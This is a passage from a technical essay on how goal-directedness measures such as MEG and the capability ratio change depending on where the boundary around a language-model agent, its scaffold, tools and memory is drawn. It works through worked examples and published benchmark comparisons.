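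The analyst can also draw a boundary between the reasoning and the answer. If the reasoning is part of the environment, and the final choice between A and B is conditioned only on its conclusion, then copying the conclusion is the best policy, and a model that does so scores 0.693. Summing out the reasoning gives a score of 0.082. The reasoning plays the same role as the unreliable memory in the corridor.

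Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) faced this choice in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, where they had the model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids. They found that once the model had finished reasoning, the probability it gave to its chosen move converged to 1, so that probability was a poor guide to the model's uncertainty. They instead estimated its policy from how often it made each move across repeated runs, which in effect averages over the reasoning.

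### Three votes

Many scaffolds ask a model the same question several times and deliver the most common answer. Suppose the model answers a two-option question three times, and each answer is independently right with probability 0.7. The majority is right when all three answers are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.$$

With the boundary around the model, there are three decisions. Each scores 0.693 − 0.611 = 0.082, so together they score 0.247. With the boundary around the model and scaffold, there is one decision, which is right 78.4% of the time, and it scores 0.693 − 0.522 = 0.171. The samples have the higher raw score. But their ceiling is 2.079, so their normalised score is 0.119, while the final answer's is 0.247. (That the samples' raw score and the answer's normalised score both round to 0.247 is a coincidence.)

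More votes widen both gaps.

| Samples | Accuracy of the vote | Samples, total score | Samples, normalised | Final answer, score | Final answer, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.082 | 0.119 | 0.082 | 0.119 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 0.247 | 0.119 | 0.171 | 0.247 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 0.411 | 0.119 | 0.248 | 0.358 |
| 11 | 92.2% | 0.905 | 0.119 | 0.419 | 0.604 |
| 101 | over 99.99% | 8.311 | 0.119 | 0.693 | 1.000 |

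Within each row, the system stays the same and only the boundary moves. Each successive row adds samples, which changes the system itself and its accuracy.

Taking a majority vote can't raise the raw score above that of the three samples together. The score here measures how far, statistically, the system's answers are from uniformly random ones. If the three samples were uniformly random, their majority would be too, so the vote applies the same step to the real samples and the random ones. By the data-processing inequality, applying the same step to two sources can't make them easier to tell apart.

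The samples score 0.247 whether the goal is for each of them to be correct or for the majority to be correct. The choice of goal would matter if all three were always correct. Two correct votes are enough to win, so the majority goal wouldn't fully predict the third vote, and the samples would score below their ceiling with that goal.

The score also depends on the assumption that no sample has access to the others. Suppose the causal model gives each sample access to the earlier ones, although the real samples don't depend on them, and the goal is a correct majority. The most random policy with the same success rate then produces a correct majority 78.4% of the time and spreads probability evenly over the vote combinations that produce one. The samples' score falls from 0.247 to 0.171, the same as the final answer's.

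The final answer's score also depends on whether the samples are independent. Suppose the model gets the same 70% of questions right and the same 30% wrong, however often the scaffold samples it. The three samples then always agree, so the vote is right only 70% of the time. The final answer scores 0.082, the same as a single sample, but the samples' total is still 0.247 because it counts the same success three times.

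Voting also makes a model that is usually wrong fail more often. If each sample is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, and the score rises from 0.020 for a single answer to 0.044 for the vote. The signed variant of MEG would make both scores negative.

### A checker that knows the answer

Now suppose there are ten options, and the model writes five candidate answers, each independently right with probability 0.3. A scaffold with a perfect checker delivers a right candidate if there is one and a wrong one otherwise. The delivered answer is wrong only if all five candidates are, so its accuracy is $1 - 0.7^5 = 0.832$.

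The most random policy that is right 30% of the time divides its errors equally among the nine wrong options. Each candidate therefore scores

$$0.3 \ln \frac{0.3}{0.1} + 0.7 \ln \frac{0.7}{0.9} = 0.154,$$

and the five together score 0.768. The delivered answer scores

$$0.832 \ln \frac{0.832}{0.1} + 0.168 \ln \frac{0.168}{0.9} = 1.480.$$

This time the score rises when the boundary widens, from 0.768 to 1.480. The normalised score rises even more, from 0.067 to 0.643.

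The vote depends only on the candidate answers, but the checker's choice also depends on which answer is right. The checker therefore adds information about the goal that the candidates don't contain. If the model is replaced with one that guesses uniformly among the ten options, its candidates score zero. At least one of the five is still right 41.0% of the time, and the checker selects it, so the delivered answer scores 0.328 nats, all of it due to the checker.

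The same five candidates give very different answers under different scaffolds.

| Candidates | What the scaffold delivers | Accuracy | Score of the candidates | Score of the delivered answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each right 30% of the time | One candidate at random | 30.0% | 0.768 | 0.154 |
| Same | The most common answer, with ties broken at random | 45.5% | 0.768 | 0.417 |
| Same | The checker's choice | 83.2% | 0.768 | 1.480 |
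| Uniform guesses | The checker's choice | 41.0% | 0 | 0.328 |

(The second row assumes that wrong candidates are spread evenly over the nine wrong options. The candidates' scores are for the goal that each of them be right.)

The analyst could also keep the candidates in the model and add the checker's choice among the five as a sixth decision. If every decision can observe everything before it, the score for delivering a right answer is again 1.480, because a random choice among five random candidates is right one time in ten, just like a single random answer. But the ceiling is now $5 \ln 10 + \ln 5 = 13.1$, so the normalised score is only 0.113.

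Real checkers are rarely perfect. Tests can check whether a program runs correctly on some inputs, but a user asking for advice has no such tests, and a second language model acting as judge may make the same mistakes as the first. A checker that picks candidates regardless of whether they are correct adds nothing, as in the first row.

### A tool that sometimes fails

Suppose a model chooses among ten search queries, only one of which can lead to the right answer. It picks that query with probability 0.9. The tool fails 20% of the time. A wrong query or a failed search produces one of nine wrong answers at random, and the scaffold delivers whatever the tool returns.

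With the tool outside the boundary, the query is the decision. The right query leads to the right answer 80% of the time and the others never do, so the failures only rescale the utilities. The score is

$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.1} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.9} = 1.758.$$

With the tool inside, the decision is the delivered answer, which is right with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. It scores

$$0.72 \ln \frac{0.72}{0.1} + 0.28 \ln \frac{0.28}{0.9} = 1.094.$$

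The ceiling is $\ln 10 = 2.303$ in both cases, so the normalised score falls from 0.76 to 0.48. Errors that were previously part of the environment now lower the agent's score, as happened when the analyst merged the thermostat with its unreliable heater.

| How often the tool works | Accuracy of the answer | Score of the query | Score of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 1.758 | 1.758 |
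| 80% | 72% | 1.758 | 1.094 |
| 50% | 45% | 1.758 | 0.406 |
| 11.1% | 10% | 1.758 | 0 |
| Never | 0% | 0 | 0.105 |

In the fourth row, the combined system is right exactly as often as a uniform guess, so its answers show no sign of a goal, but its queries show one as clearly as they do with a perfect tool. In the last row, the query has no effect on the answer, so it scores zero. The answer scores a little above zero because random guessing would sometimes be right.

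The vote, the checker and the tool give different results on random inputs. Five random candidates yield a right answer 10% of the time after a vote, which is no better than chance, and 41% of the time after a check. A random query yields a right answer 8% of the time when the tool works 80% of the time. A tool that corrected bad queries, as a search engine might, would act like the checker. It would add its own information about the right answer, so counting it as part of the agent could raise the score.

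### One model in two harnesses

Accuracy was the same under every boundary in these examples. Published comparisons of scaffolds usually change the scaffold rather than the boundary, and find that the same model performs better or worse.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, turn-based games in which players must work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. Under the Standard harness, the model can save notes and carry them forward. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning state between requests, in a form outsiders can't read, and compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

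The two headline figures are each harness's best result, and they come from different reasoning settings. At the "max" setting, Astra scores 62.7% with one harness and 98.6% with the other. At "high", it scores 54.8% and 99.9%, and at "low", 17.5% and 98.0%. The gap between harnesses is large at every setting, but it is 35.9 points at "max" and 80.5 points at "low".

OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and compacted the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this result, since it sells access to both features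 and recommends them in the article. But ARC Prize runs the benchmark, and its figures for Astra show a similar effect.

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from a change in the network's inputs, not from a shift in the boundary. ARC Prize did the equivalent of giving the mouse in the earlier example a better nose. The network is the same in both harnesses and would give the same probabilities for the same input, but the harnesses give it different inputs, so it makes different moves and gets different results.

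To redraw the boundary, an analyst would keep the same runs from one harness and change only what counts as the agent. With the Standard harness, the notes could count as part of the environment, and the alternatives would then be other ways of playing with the same limited notes. If the notes counted as part of the agent instead, the alternatives would include players who remember everything. Astra's result would be 62.7% either way, but its MEG score would probably be lower in the second case, as it was for the program with the faulty memory. Nobody can calculate the two MEG scores from the published figures, because an ARC-AGI-3 score reflects how few actions a player needs compared with people and can't be used as a success rate.

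ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which had a sandbox where Astra could run its own code. In a maze game with moving guards, Astra wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and patrols. ARC Prize says these results reflect the combined performance of the model and its tools. That counts the tools as part of the agent, which seems reasonable when the model has built some of them itself.

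### How much does the scaffold usually matter?

ARC-AGI-3 is unusually dependent on memory, so other benchmarks may show smaller gaps. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds across five models on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. He registered his hypotheses before collecting the data. On the harder of two levels, Claude Opus 4.7 was right 56% of the time with a simple loop that alternates reasoning and acting, and 84% of the time with a scaffold that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater.

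The 28-point gap leaves out attempts affected by a software fault. When Starace counted those as wrong, the gap was 14 points. Some of the difference may also be due to the tools, because the simple loop had different tools from the other two scaffolds. Those two were more structured and had identical tools. At the harder level, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's accuracy was 75.2% with the planner, actor and rater and 86.0% with the scaffold that writes a plan and then carries it out, a difference of about 11 points.

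Coding results are more mixed. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three open-weight models under three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The best and worst scaffolds differed by 7.5 points for Inkling, but by only 0.9 for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3, which both solved more than 95% of the tasks under every scaffold and so had little room to vary. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in which attempts succeeded, while the task explained 32%. The scaffold had more effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

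*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects much larger gaps, including one on a public leaderboard where GPT-5 Medium scores 46% with one scaffold and 12% with another. But small tests can exaggerate such gaps. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold changed the number of tasks one model solved by up to four out of 15, but rerunning another model with identical settings changed its total by two.

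All these comparisons involve rebuilt systems, as the experiments with paths on the floor did. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends using several scaffolds when evaluating a model, and treating the scaffold as part of what is measured when evaluating a deployed system. An analyst using MEG faces the same choice, but the two boundaries can also give different scores for the same runs.

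### Why nobody has a score for a real agent

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a MEG score for a deployed language-model agent. MacDermott and colleagues suggested that an empirical measure could help researchers and companies track how goal-directed language models are, but their own CliffWorld experiments ran on a laptop.

Half of the calculation, the average over what the system actually does, is easy. MacDermott and colleagues show that records of complete runs are enough to estimate that average without bias, and companies that deploy agents may already keep such records.

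The other half requires trying out other policies in the environment, from nearly random ones to ones that pursue the opposite of the goal. For an agent that edits a company's code or sends its emails, doing this for real would be reckless. The analyst would need a simulation that responds to strange behaviour as the real world would, including how people would react to the emails.

The score is also hard to compute. MacDermott and colleagues' algorithm calculates a soft value for every option in every state. If the state is the text so far, there are $10^{50}$ possible texts of only ten tokens. They concede that the calculation may be intractable for large problems, and suggest estimating the soft values by sampling or other approximations. But random sampling doesn't help much at the token level, since a uniformly random reply would produce a particular three-token answer only once in $10^{15}$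 attempts.

Just measuring the agent's own performance can also be expensive. ARC Prize's evaluation of Astra with the Standard harness cost $26,098 at the "max" setting and $49,791 with reasoning turned off.

A more technical problem arises when the harness discards old messages. The agent is then not a Markov decision process, for the same reason that the chains of unreliable copies are not, so the algorithm doesn't apply to it. The analyst can avoid this by putting the memory inside the boundary and comparing the agent with policies that remember everything. But then the analyst has chosen the boundary to make the calculation easier, not to suit the question they wanted to answer.

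Scoring actions in a small, simulated world would avoid most of these difficulties. Arghal and colleagues' grids have at most 225 squares, four possible moves and fully known rules. The researchers measured how often the model made an optimal move, how random its moves were and how far its policy was from an optimal one, but they didn't measure MEG. (*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, instead measures models relative to their own capabilities.) If reaching the goal is taken as the known utility, calculating MEG would require only the model's average success and the soft values for each grid.

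MEG scores might differ considerably from accuracy. Suppose an agent always reaches a square three steps across and three steps up in six moves. The maximum score is $6 \ln 4 = 8.318$ nats, which the agent gets in a maze with only one route. In an open grid, there are 20 equally short routes, and we can't predict from the goal which one the agent will take, so it scores $8.318 - \ln 20 = 5.322$. Arghal and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B made an optimal move every time in open grids and 66.6% of the time in the most maze-like ones. Even its perfect play in the open grids would get a MEG score well below the maximum.

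## Do other measures of goal-directedness shift in the same way?

Other measures shift too, but by different amounts and sometimes in different directions. On a capability-based measure, a program whose memory is right 90% of the time scores 1.0 if the faulty memory counts as a limit on what it can do, and 0.8 if it doesn't. A causal test counts a thermostat as an agent only when it is considered together with its designers. Abel and colleagues' claim that agency depends on a frame of reference therefore applies to these measures as well as to MEG.

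### Performance relative to capability

An agent can do badly because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt, Cristina Gârbacea and colleagues object that measures like MEG ignore this difference by equating goal-directedness with task performance. The objection is mostly fair, since the MEG score for a known goal usually depends only on how well the system does. But MEG does allow for missing information, because it compares the system only with policies that have the same observations.

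Their own measure is a ratio:

$$\text{capability ratio} = \frac{r - r_{\text{random}}}{r_{\text{full}} - r_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $r$ is the agent's average total reward, $r_{\text{random}}$ is the average for a uniformly random policy, and $r_{\text{full}}$ is the highest average that any policy with the agent's level of capability can reach. The numerator is the agent's improvement over chance, and the denominator is the improvement it would achieve if it fully used its capabilities. An agent with poor abilities can therefore still score 1 by doing its best. A negative score means that the agent does worse than chance, so consistent failure doesn't count as success, unlike in the unsigned version of MEG.

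To estimate capability, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues test a language model separately on each part of a task. In their simplest task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. A simulation then uses the errors from that test to calculate how tall the towers would be if the model measured as carefully as it can.

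With five blocks, a random pair averages 15.0 cm and the tallest pair averages 17.5 cm. Suppose a model could average 17.2 cm given its measuring errors, but its towers average only 16.6 cm. It scores (16.6 − 15.0)/(17.2 − 15.0) = 0.73. If the standard were perfect measurement, it would score (16.6 − 15.0)/(17.5 − 15.0) = 0.64.

Other tasks required the model to arrange blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In some versions, the environment replaced 20% of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

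The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in March and April 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most did not fully use their capabilities, especially when they had to gather information. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest, and the results can't rule out that these two fully used theirs. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each only once. Prompting a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

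Much newer models have since replaced all eight. The researchers also tested them without scaffolds, and left out reasoning models because those models often made up the environment's replies. The results are therefore better evidence that effort can be separated from ability than evidence of how today's agents behave.

### Is a leaky memory a limit on capability?

The program in the corridor turns the correct way 90% of the time, and a random program does so half the time. Whether the memory counts as part of the agent affects the score by changing what the agent is considered capable of. If the leaky memory limits its capability, the best the program could do is 90%, and its score is (0.9 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 1.0. If the program is instead compared with one that has perfect memory, its score is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

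Testing each ability separately can help answer this question. If the program also forgets one cue in ten when remembering is its only job, the forgetting looks like a real limit. If it remembers perfectly in the separate test and forgets only in the corridor, 0.8 is the better score. But the tester still has to choose the test, and that choice can change the score. A program with the ten-step memory would pass a test of immediate recall, which would make its score in the corridor 0.35. A test of recall after ten steps would make that score 1.0.

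Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues acknowledge that the method also assumes small tasks require less motivation than large ones. A model that was equally careless on both would appear to have little ability and could score 1.

Unlike any MEG score, a ratio above 1 shows that the tester has misjudged the agent's capabilities. Suppose a program can remember only 90% of cues unaided but always turns the right way because it uses a notebook in the corridor. If the tester ignored the notebook when measuring capability, the ratio would be (1 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 1.25.

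The table applies the ratio to some of the earlier examples. When the memory or tool is inside the boundary, the standard is perfect performance.

| System | Boundary or unit of decision | MEG | Normalised MEG | Capability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% memory | Memory outside | 0.693 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Same | Memory summed out | 0.368 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Ten-step memory | Memory outside | 0.693 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
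| Same | Memory summed out | 0.062 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Perfect notebook | Turn only | 0.693 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Same | Writing and turn | 1.386 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model with a search tool that works 80% of the time | Query | 1.758 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Same | Answer the tool returns | 1.094 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Model that tosses a coin between A and B | Answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same | Token | 5.063 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

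Adding a perfect link to a chain doesn't change the ratio, so the doubling of the raw score is specific to MEG. The other shifts go in the same direction in both measures, though near chance the ratio falls more slowly than the MEG score. If a program turns the correct way with probability $(1 + g)/2$, its ratio is $g$, while its MEG score is about $g^2/2$. Halving the program's advantage over chance therefore halves the ratio but cuts the MEG score to about a quarter.

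Moving the boundary also changes the ratio, because it changes the random baseline. In the example with five candidate answers and a perfect checker, the delivered answer is right 83.2% of the time. If the checker is outside the agent, random candidates yield a right answer 41.0% of the time, and the ratio is 0.72. If the checker is inside, a random answer is right 10% of the time, and the ratio is 0.81. As with MEG, counting the checker as part of the agent raises the score.

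### Agent or device?

MEG compares a goal with a random guess, which is a weak rival. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare it with a mechanical description instead. Their "agent" models choose the best action for some goal, apart from occasional errors. Their "device" models are tables that list how the system responds to each input. They give the two kinds of model equal prior probability and use Bayes' rule:

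$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

$M_g$ is the average probability the agent models assign to the system's behaviour, and $M_d$ is the same average for the device models. Orseau and colleagues treat a thermostat as a borderline case because "if it's cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature near the target". A network that plays Go well is easier to describe by its goal, since the mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers.

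They tried the method on an object moving around a grid, and their formulas also work for the corridor. For two options and a single goal, they reduce to

$$M_g = \frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{k}}, \qquad M_d = \prod_o \frac{1}{(n_o+1)\binom{n_o}{j_o}},$$

where $k$ of the $T$ choices are right, and the system makes one of the two choices $j_o$ times out of the $n_o$ times it observes $o$. The agent models have one unknown error rate to learn, while the device models have one unknown frequency for each observation.

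Suppose the program with the 90% memory makes 20 trips and sees each observation ten times. If the memory is outside, the program follows it every time, so $M_g = 1/21$ and $M_d = 1/121$, and the probability that the program is an agent is 0.85. If the memory is inside, the program makes two wrong turns, one for each cue, so $M_g = 1/3{,}990$ and $M_d = 1/12{,}100$, and the probability is 0.75. The probability falls, as the MEG score does, but not by much, because errors also make the behaviour harder for a table of responses to predict.

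Suppose the heater is stuck on and runs for 20 hours, 14 of them after a cold reading. If the model includes the reading as an observation, the probability that the heater is an agent is 0.0001, because "always on" predicts its behaviour far better than a goal of comfort does. If the model leaves the reading out, the probability is exactly 0.5, however long the heater runs. "Always on" is then both the best policy and the simplest mechanical description, so the heater's behaviour can't favour either explanation. Leaving the reading out raises both measures sharply, but only MEG reaches its maximum, going from 0.082 to 0.693.

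Both measures need someone to specify the system first. Orseau and colleagues assume that someone has already picked out the system and can tell its inputs from its outputs. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Biehl and Virgo propose checking whether a system's internal states can be read as beliefs on which it acts optimally. They are more explicit about the difficulty, adding that deciding which physical systems are agents may first require clarifying how to obtain a candidate system from a universe that has no outside causes.

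### Systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. The paper criticises Orseau and colleagues for looking only at what a system actually does, and the same objection applies to MEG.

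In their example, another mouse chooses left or right on an icy floor and slips the opposite way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse gets it 70% of the time by choosing right and 30% by choosing left. An experimenter then changes that probability to 0.1 and lets the mouse learn about the change. The mouse counts as an agent if it starts choosing left.

Kenton and colleagues' causal model pairs each ordinary variable with a second variable, its mechanism, which determines how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The probability of slipping is part of one mechanism, and the mouse's decision rule is another. Their algorithm identifies decisions by finding which mechanisms respond to changes in other mechanisms.

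A mouse that habitually goes right, and would keep doing so after the cheese moved, isn't an agent on this test. It still scores 0.693 on MEG when the cheese is usually on the right, because going right is the single best policy. The two measures agree if the model includes the experimenter's setting as something the mouse observes, with the cheese usually on the right half the time and usually on the left the other half. A mouse that adapts still scores 0.693, while the habitual mouse now gets the cheese half the time overall and scores zero. MacDermott and colleagues suggest computing MEG under such interventions, but leave this to future work.

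Kenton and colleagues say the adaptation test's answer can also depend on whether one considers the process that created the system. If someone changed a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would work as before, so they don't count it as an agent. But its designers would probably have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, a trained reinforcement-learning policy generally isn't an agent, but the training process is. Kenton and colleagues argue that simple agents often derive much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

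Widening the boundary beyond the machine to include the people who designed and built it changes the answer from no to yes. This is a larger shift than any in the corridor, where moving a leaky memory changes only the score.

MacDermott and colleagues object that the verdict also depends on labels. The test requires some variables to be mechanisms, but nothing in the definition says what makes a variable a mechanism. The mouse that sees the cheese and moves towards it can be modelled either way. If the cheese's position is a mechanism, moving towards it is adaptation, and the mouse is an agent. If the position is an ordinary variable, the same behaviour is just a response to an observation, and the algorithm finds no agent. The MEG score is the same under both labels. (MacDermott and Everitt are among the authors of both papers, so this is partly self-criticism.)

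The labels "mechanism" and "ordinary variable" aren't completely arbitrary. Kenton and colleagues imagine a mouse placed in the same grid repeatedly. A mechanism stays fixed over many episodes, so the mouse can learn about it, while an ordinary variable takes a new value each time. This helps when a system has clear episodes, but the analyst must still decide how long an episode is. For example, a language model with fixed weights may act differently when its prompt says that a tool now works in reverse. The model has adapted if the prompt describes a mechanism, but if the prompt is just another observation, the model has responded as its fixed policy always would.

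### Can the boundary be taken out of the calculation?

Reinforcement-learning theory has a similar problem, and Jiang offers a repair. In his two-situation example from earlier, a learner that can't tell the situations apart estimates a reward of 0.5 in both. The standard theorem guarantees at least

$$v^\star - 2\sqrt{C(\epsilon + \epsilon_{\text{approx}})},$$

where $v^\star$ is the best possible average reward, $C$ measures how well the data cover the possible actions, $\epsilon$ is the error from limited data and $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is the average squared error of the best estimate available to the learner. Here $v^\star = 0.5$, $C = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0$. If the situations are merged, the estimate is exactly right and the guarantee is 0.5. If they are separate, the estimate is off by 0.5 in each, so $\epsilon_{\text{approx}} = 0.25$ and the guarantee is 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5.

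Jiang requires the estimate to be right only on average, over the distributions of situations and actions that the learner's own policies can produce, rather than in every situation. A further condition ensures that fitting the data will find such an estimate. The average reward is 0.5 however one describes the situations, so the estimate is valid and the guarantee is 0.5 under both descriptions. He also compares the learner with the policy that follows from the valid estimate rather than with the best possible policy, since what is best depends on what the learner could have observed.

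The capability ratio depends only on the expected rewards of three policies, and redrawing the boundary doesn't change the expected reward of a fixed policy. If the analyst keeps the same random policy and the same fully capable policy when redrawing the boundary, the ratio can't change. It shifted in the earlier examples only because these comparison policies changed.

MEG is harder to correct for the boundary, because it uses the probabilities of decisions given their observations, and these change with the boundary even when the system doesn't. Suppose a program's memory is right on 90% of trips and the program follows it 90% of the time, so it turns the correct way on 82% of trips. Compared with the best program that has the same memory, its capability ratio is 0.8 under both boundaries. Its MEG score is 0.368 with the memory outside and 0.222 with the memory inside. Dividing each score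 by that of the best program with the same memory gives 0.53 and 0.60, which are closer but still not equal.

One fix would be to always score the same inputs and outputs, such as the turn given the cue or the final answer given the user's question. Relabelling anything in between would then have no effect. The score would keep its units and could still be read as evidence, and chains of copies would no longer inflate it. But it could no longer show which part of a system is pursuing a goal. For example, when a search tool works 11.1% of the time, the final answer scores zero, so the score would miss the 1.758 nats of evidence in the model's queries. Someone would also still have to draw a boundary by choosing which inputs and outputs to score.

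The other repair would be to replace the probabilities with expected rewards, as the capability ratio does. This would preserve the comparison with chance but lose MEG's distinctive idea that a system has a goal to the extent that the goal predicts its behaviour. It would also help little when the goal is unknown, since a search over utility functions needs a way to tell which one best fits the system's behaviour. Jiang doesn't recommend discarding boundary-dependent analyses altogether, partly because their stronger assumptions make the mathematics easier.

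### Looking inside the model

Measures based on behaviour don't show what an agent believes. An agent with a false picture of its surroundings may pursue its goal sensibly and still fail. To test for this, Arghal and colleagues added probes to their grid tests of GPT-OSS-20B. Probes are small classifiers trained to read information from a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A probe that could pick up nonlinear patterns correctly identified about 70% of the squares as walls, open squares, the goal or the agent. Even on the largest grids, it placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average.

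They then compared the model's moves with the best moves on its decoded map. On average, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on that map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map, which they take as a sign that many failures come from a poor picture of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness. But the 57.9% is hard to interpret without a baseline. In an open grid, two of the four moves are often equally good, so even an arbitrary move would often fit a somewhat inaccurate map.

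Scoring the model's moves against the decoded map puts the boundary inside the network, because it treats the model's picture of the grid as part of the environment, just as the corridor program's memory could be. Scoring them against the real grid counts errors in that picture as the agent's own. Averaged over grid sizes, 86.9% of the moves were optimal in the real grid and 82.5% were optimal on the decoded map. If the model acted only on the decoded map, its moves should normally fit that map better, so it probably uses information that the probe misses. Arghal and colleagues suggest that they lost some of this information when they reduced a blurry map to one position each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, more moves counted as optimal than in the real grid, but extra candidates also give any move more chances to count.

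Reading information from a network also doesn't prove that the network uses it. In preliminary experiments, some of the model's activations were replaced with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when this was done in all layers at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or just before the move. Replacing activations in a single layer at the tokens the probes had read from had no effect.

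These experiments assume a boundary, because the researchers treated the language model as the agent and looked inside it. They also showed the model the whole grid at every step, partly to keep memory from complicating the results. If the model had kept notes in a file, a probe of its activations could have missed notes it hadn't yet reread, so the researchers would first have had to decide whether to examine the file too.

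Looking inside a network could still help an analyst choose a target. MacDermott and colleagues hope that understanding a network's internal algorithms will reveal which variables its goal concerns, including ones nobody thought to measure. It can also show which parts affect a decision. For example, flipping the bit in the corridor program's memory makes the program turn the other way, which shows that the turn depends on the memory. But the same thing would happen if the bit were stored in a notebook beside the network, so the result doesn't establish whether the memory is part of the agent.

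## Which shifts are artifacts of the measure and which reflect real differences?

A rise in the score is an artifact of the measure if it happens because the analyst added copies of a variable or made a system's own output its target. Changes that come from including a noisy memory, an unreliable tool or a checker that has access to the answer in the agent reflect real differences. Four tests help distinguish the two kinds of shift, but none is enough alone, and a few shifts, including the one from separate samples to a majority vote, remain ambiguous.

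### Counting options and counting copies

The simplest test is to divide each score by its ceiling. If the shift disappears, it came from the number of decisions or options. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) makes a similar correction for a robot that estimates which of several goals its operator has in mind. It divides the entropy of the estimate by the logarithm of the number of goals, so the measure of uncertainty doesn't depend on how many goals there are. Dividing MEG by its ceiling removes the doubling that a perfect notebook causes in the corridor.

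A shift that disappears under normalisation can still reflect a real difference. A faultless thermostat scores 0.693 for one hour and 16.6 for 24 hours with independent readings, but its normalised score is 1 in both cases. The longer record contains more evidence because the thermostat could have got each new reading wrong. The notebook case is different because it adds a second decision without a second cue.

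A shift in the normalised score does not always reflect a real difference. Including an ear twitch that has no effect on the cheese halves a perfect mouse's normalised score, and including 199 tokens of reasoning cuts a language model's from 0.65 to 0.003. The raw score stays the same in both cases, so normalising causes the shift.

Under a second test, a shift is an artifact if it comes merely from adding copies of an existing decision. Suppose the analyst divides the wire between a thermostat and its heater into ten segments, each of which passes on the signal perfectly, and adds every segment as a decision. The score rises from 0.693 to 7.62, even though the segments add no information about the thermostat and the analyst could just as well have chosen five or fifty of them.

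Research on causation has a similar problem. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, considers adding variables to a model while leaving all the relations among the original variables unchanged. He proves that adding such variables one at a time can switch the answer to "did A cause B?" between yes and no indefinitely. He calls this "somewhat disconcerting" but doesn't think it is a problem in practice. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits it first. In a model with variables only for the throws and the broken bottle, both throws are causes. If we add variables for whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's throw is no longer a cause. Halpern argues that we should revise our verdicts as we learn more about how bottles break. He also shows that, if we set aside highly abnormal circumstances, extra variables can change the answer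 from yes to no but not back again.

His defence works when the new variable adds information, as "whose rock hit" does. A perfect copy adds none, so the copy test is a narrower and safer requirement than requiring that no new variable ever change a score.

The copy test is still needed after normalising, because normalising removes the effect of copies only when the chain is perfect. The corridor program with the 90% memory has a normalised score of 0.53 when the memory is summed out and 0.71 when it is added as a decision. Adding a perfect copy between the memory and the turn raises the score to 0.79. Eight such copies raise it to 0.92, and with more it approaches 1, although the program still takes one wrong turn in ten.

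The copy test also helps confirm that a shift is real. Summing out the 90%-accurate memory lowers the score from 0.693 to 0.368, but summing out a perfect memory leaves it at 0.693, so the drop comes from the memory's errors, not from redrawing the boundary.

### Comparing with something inert

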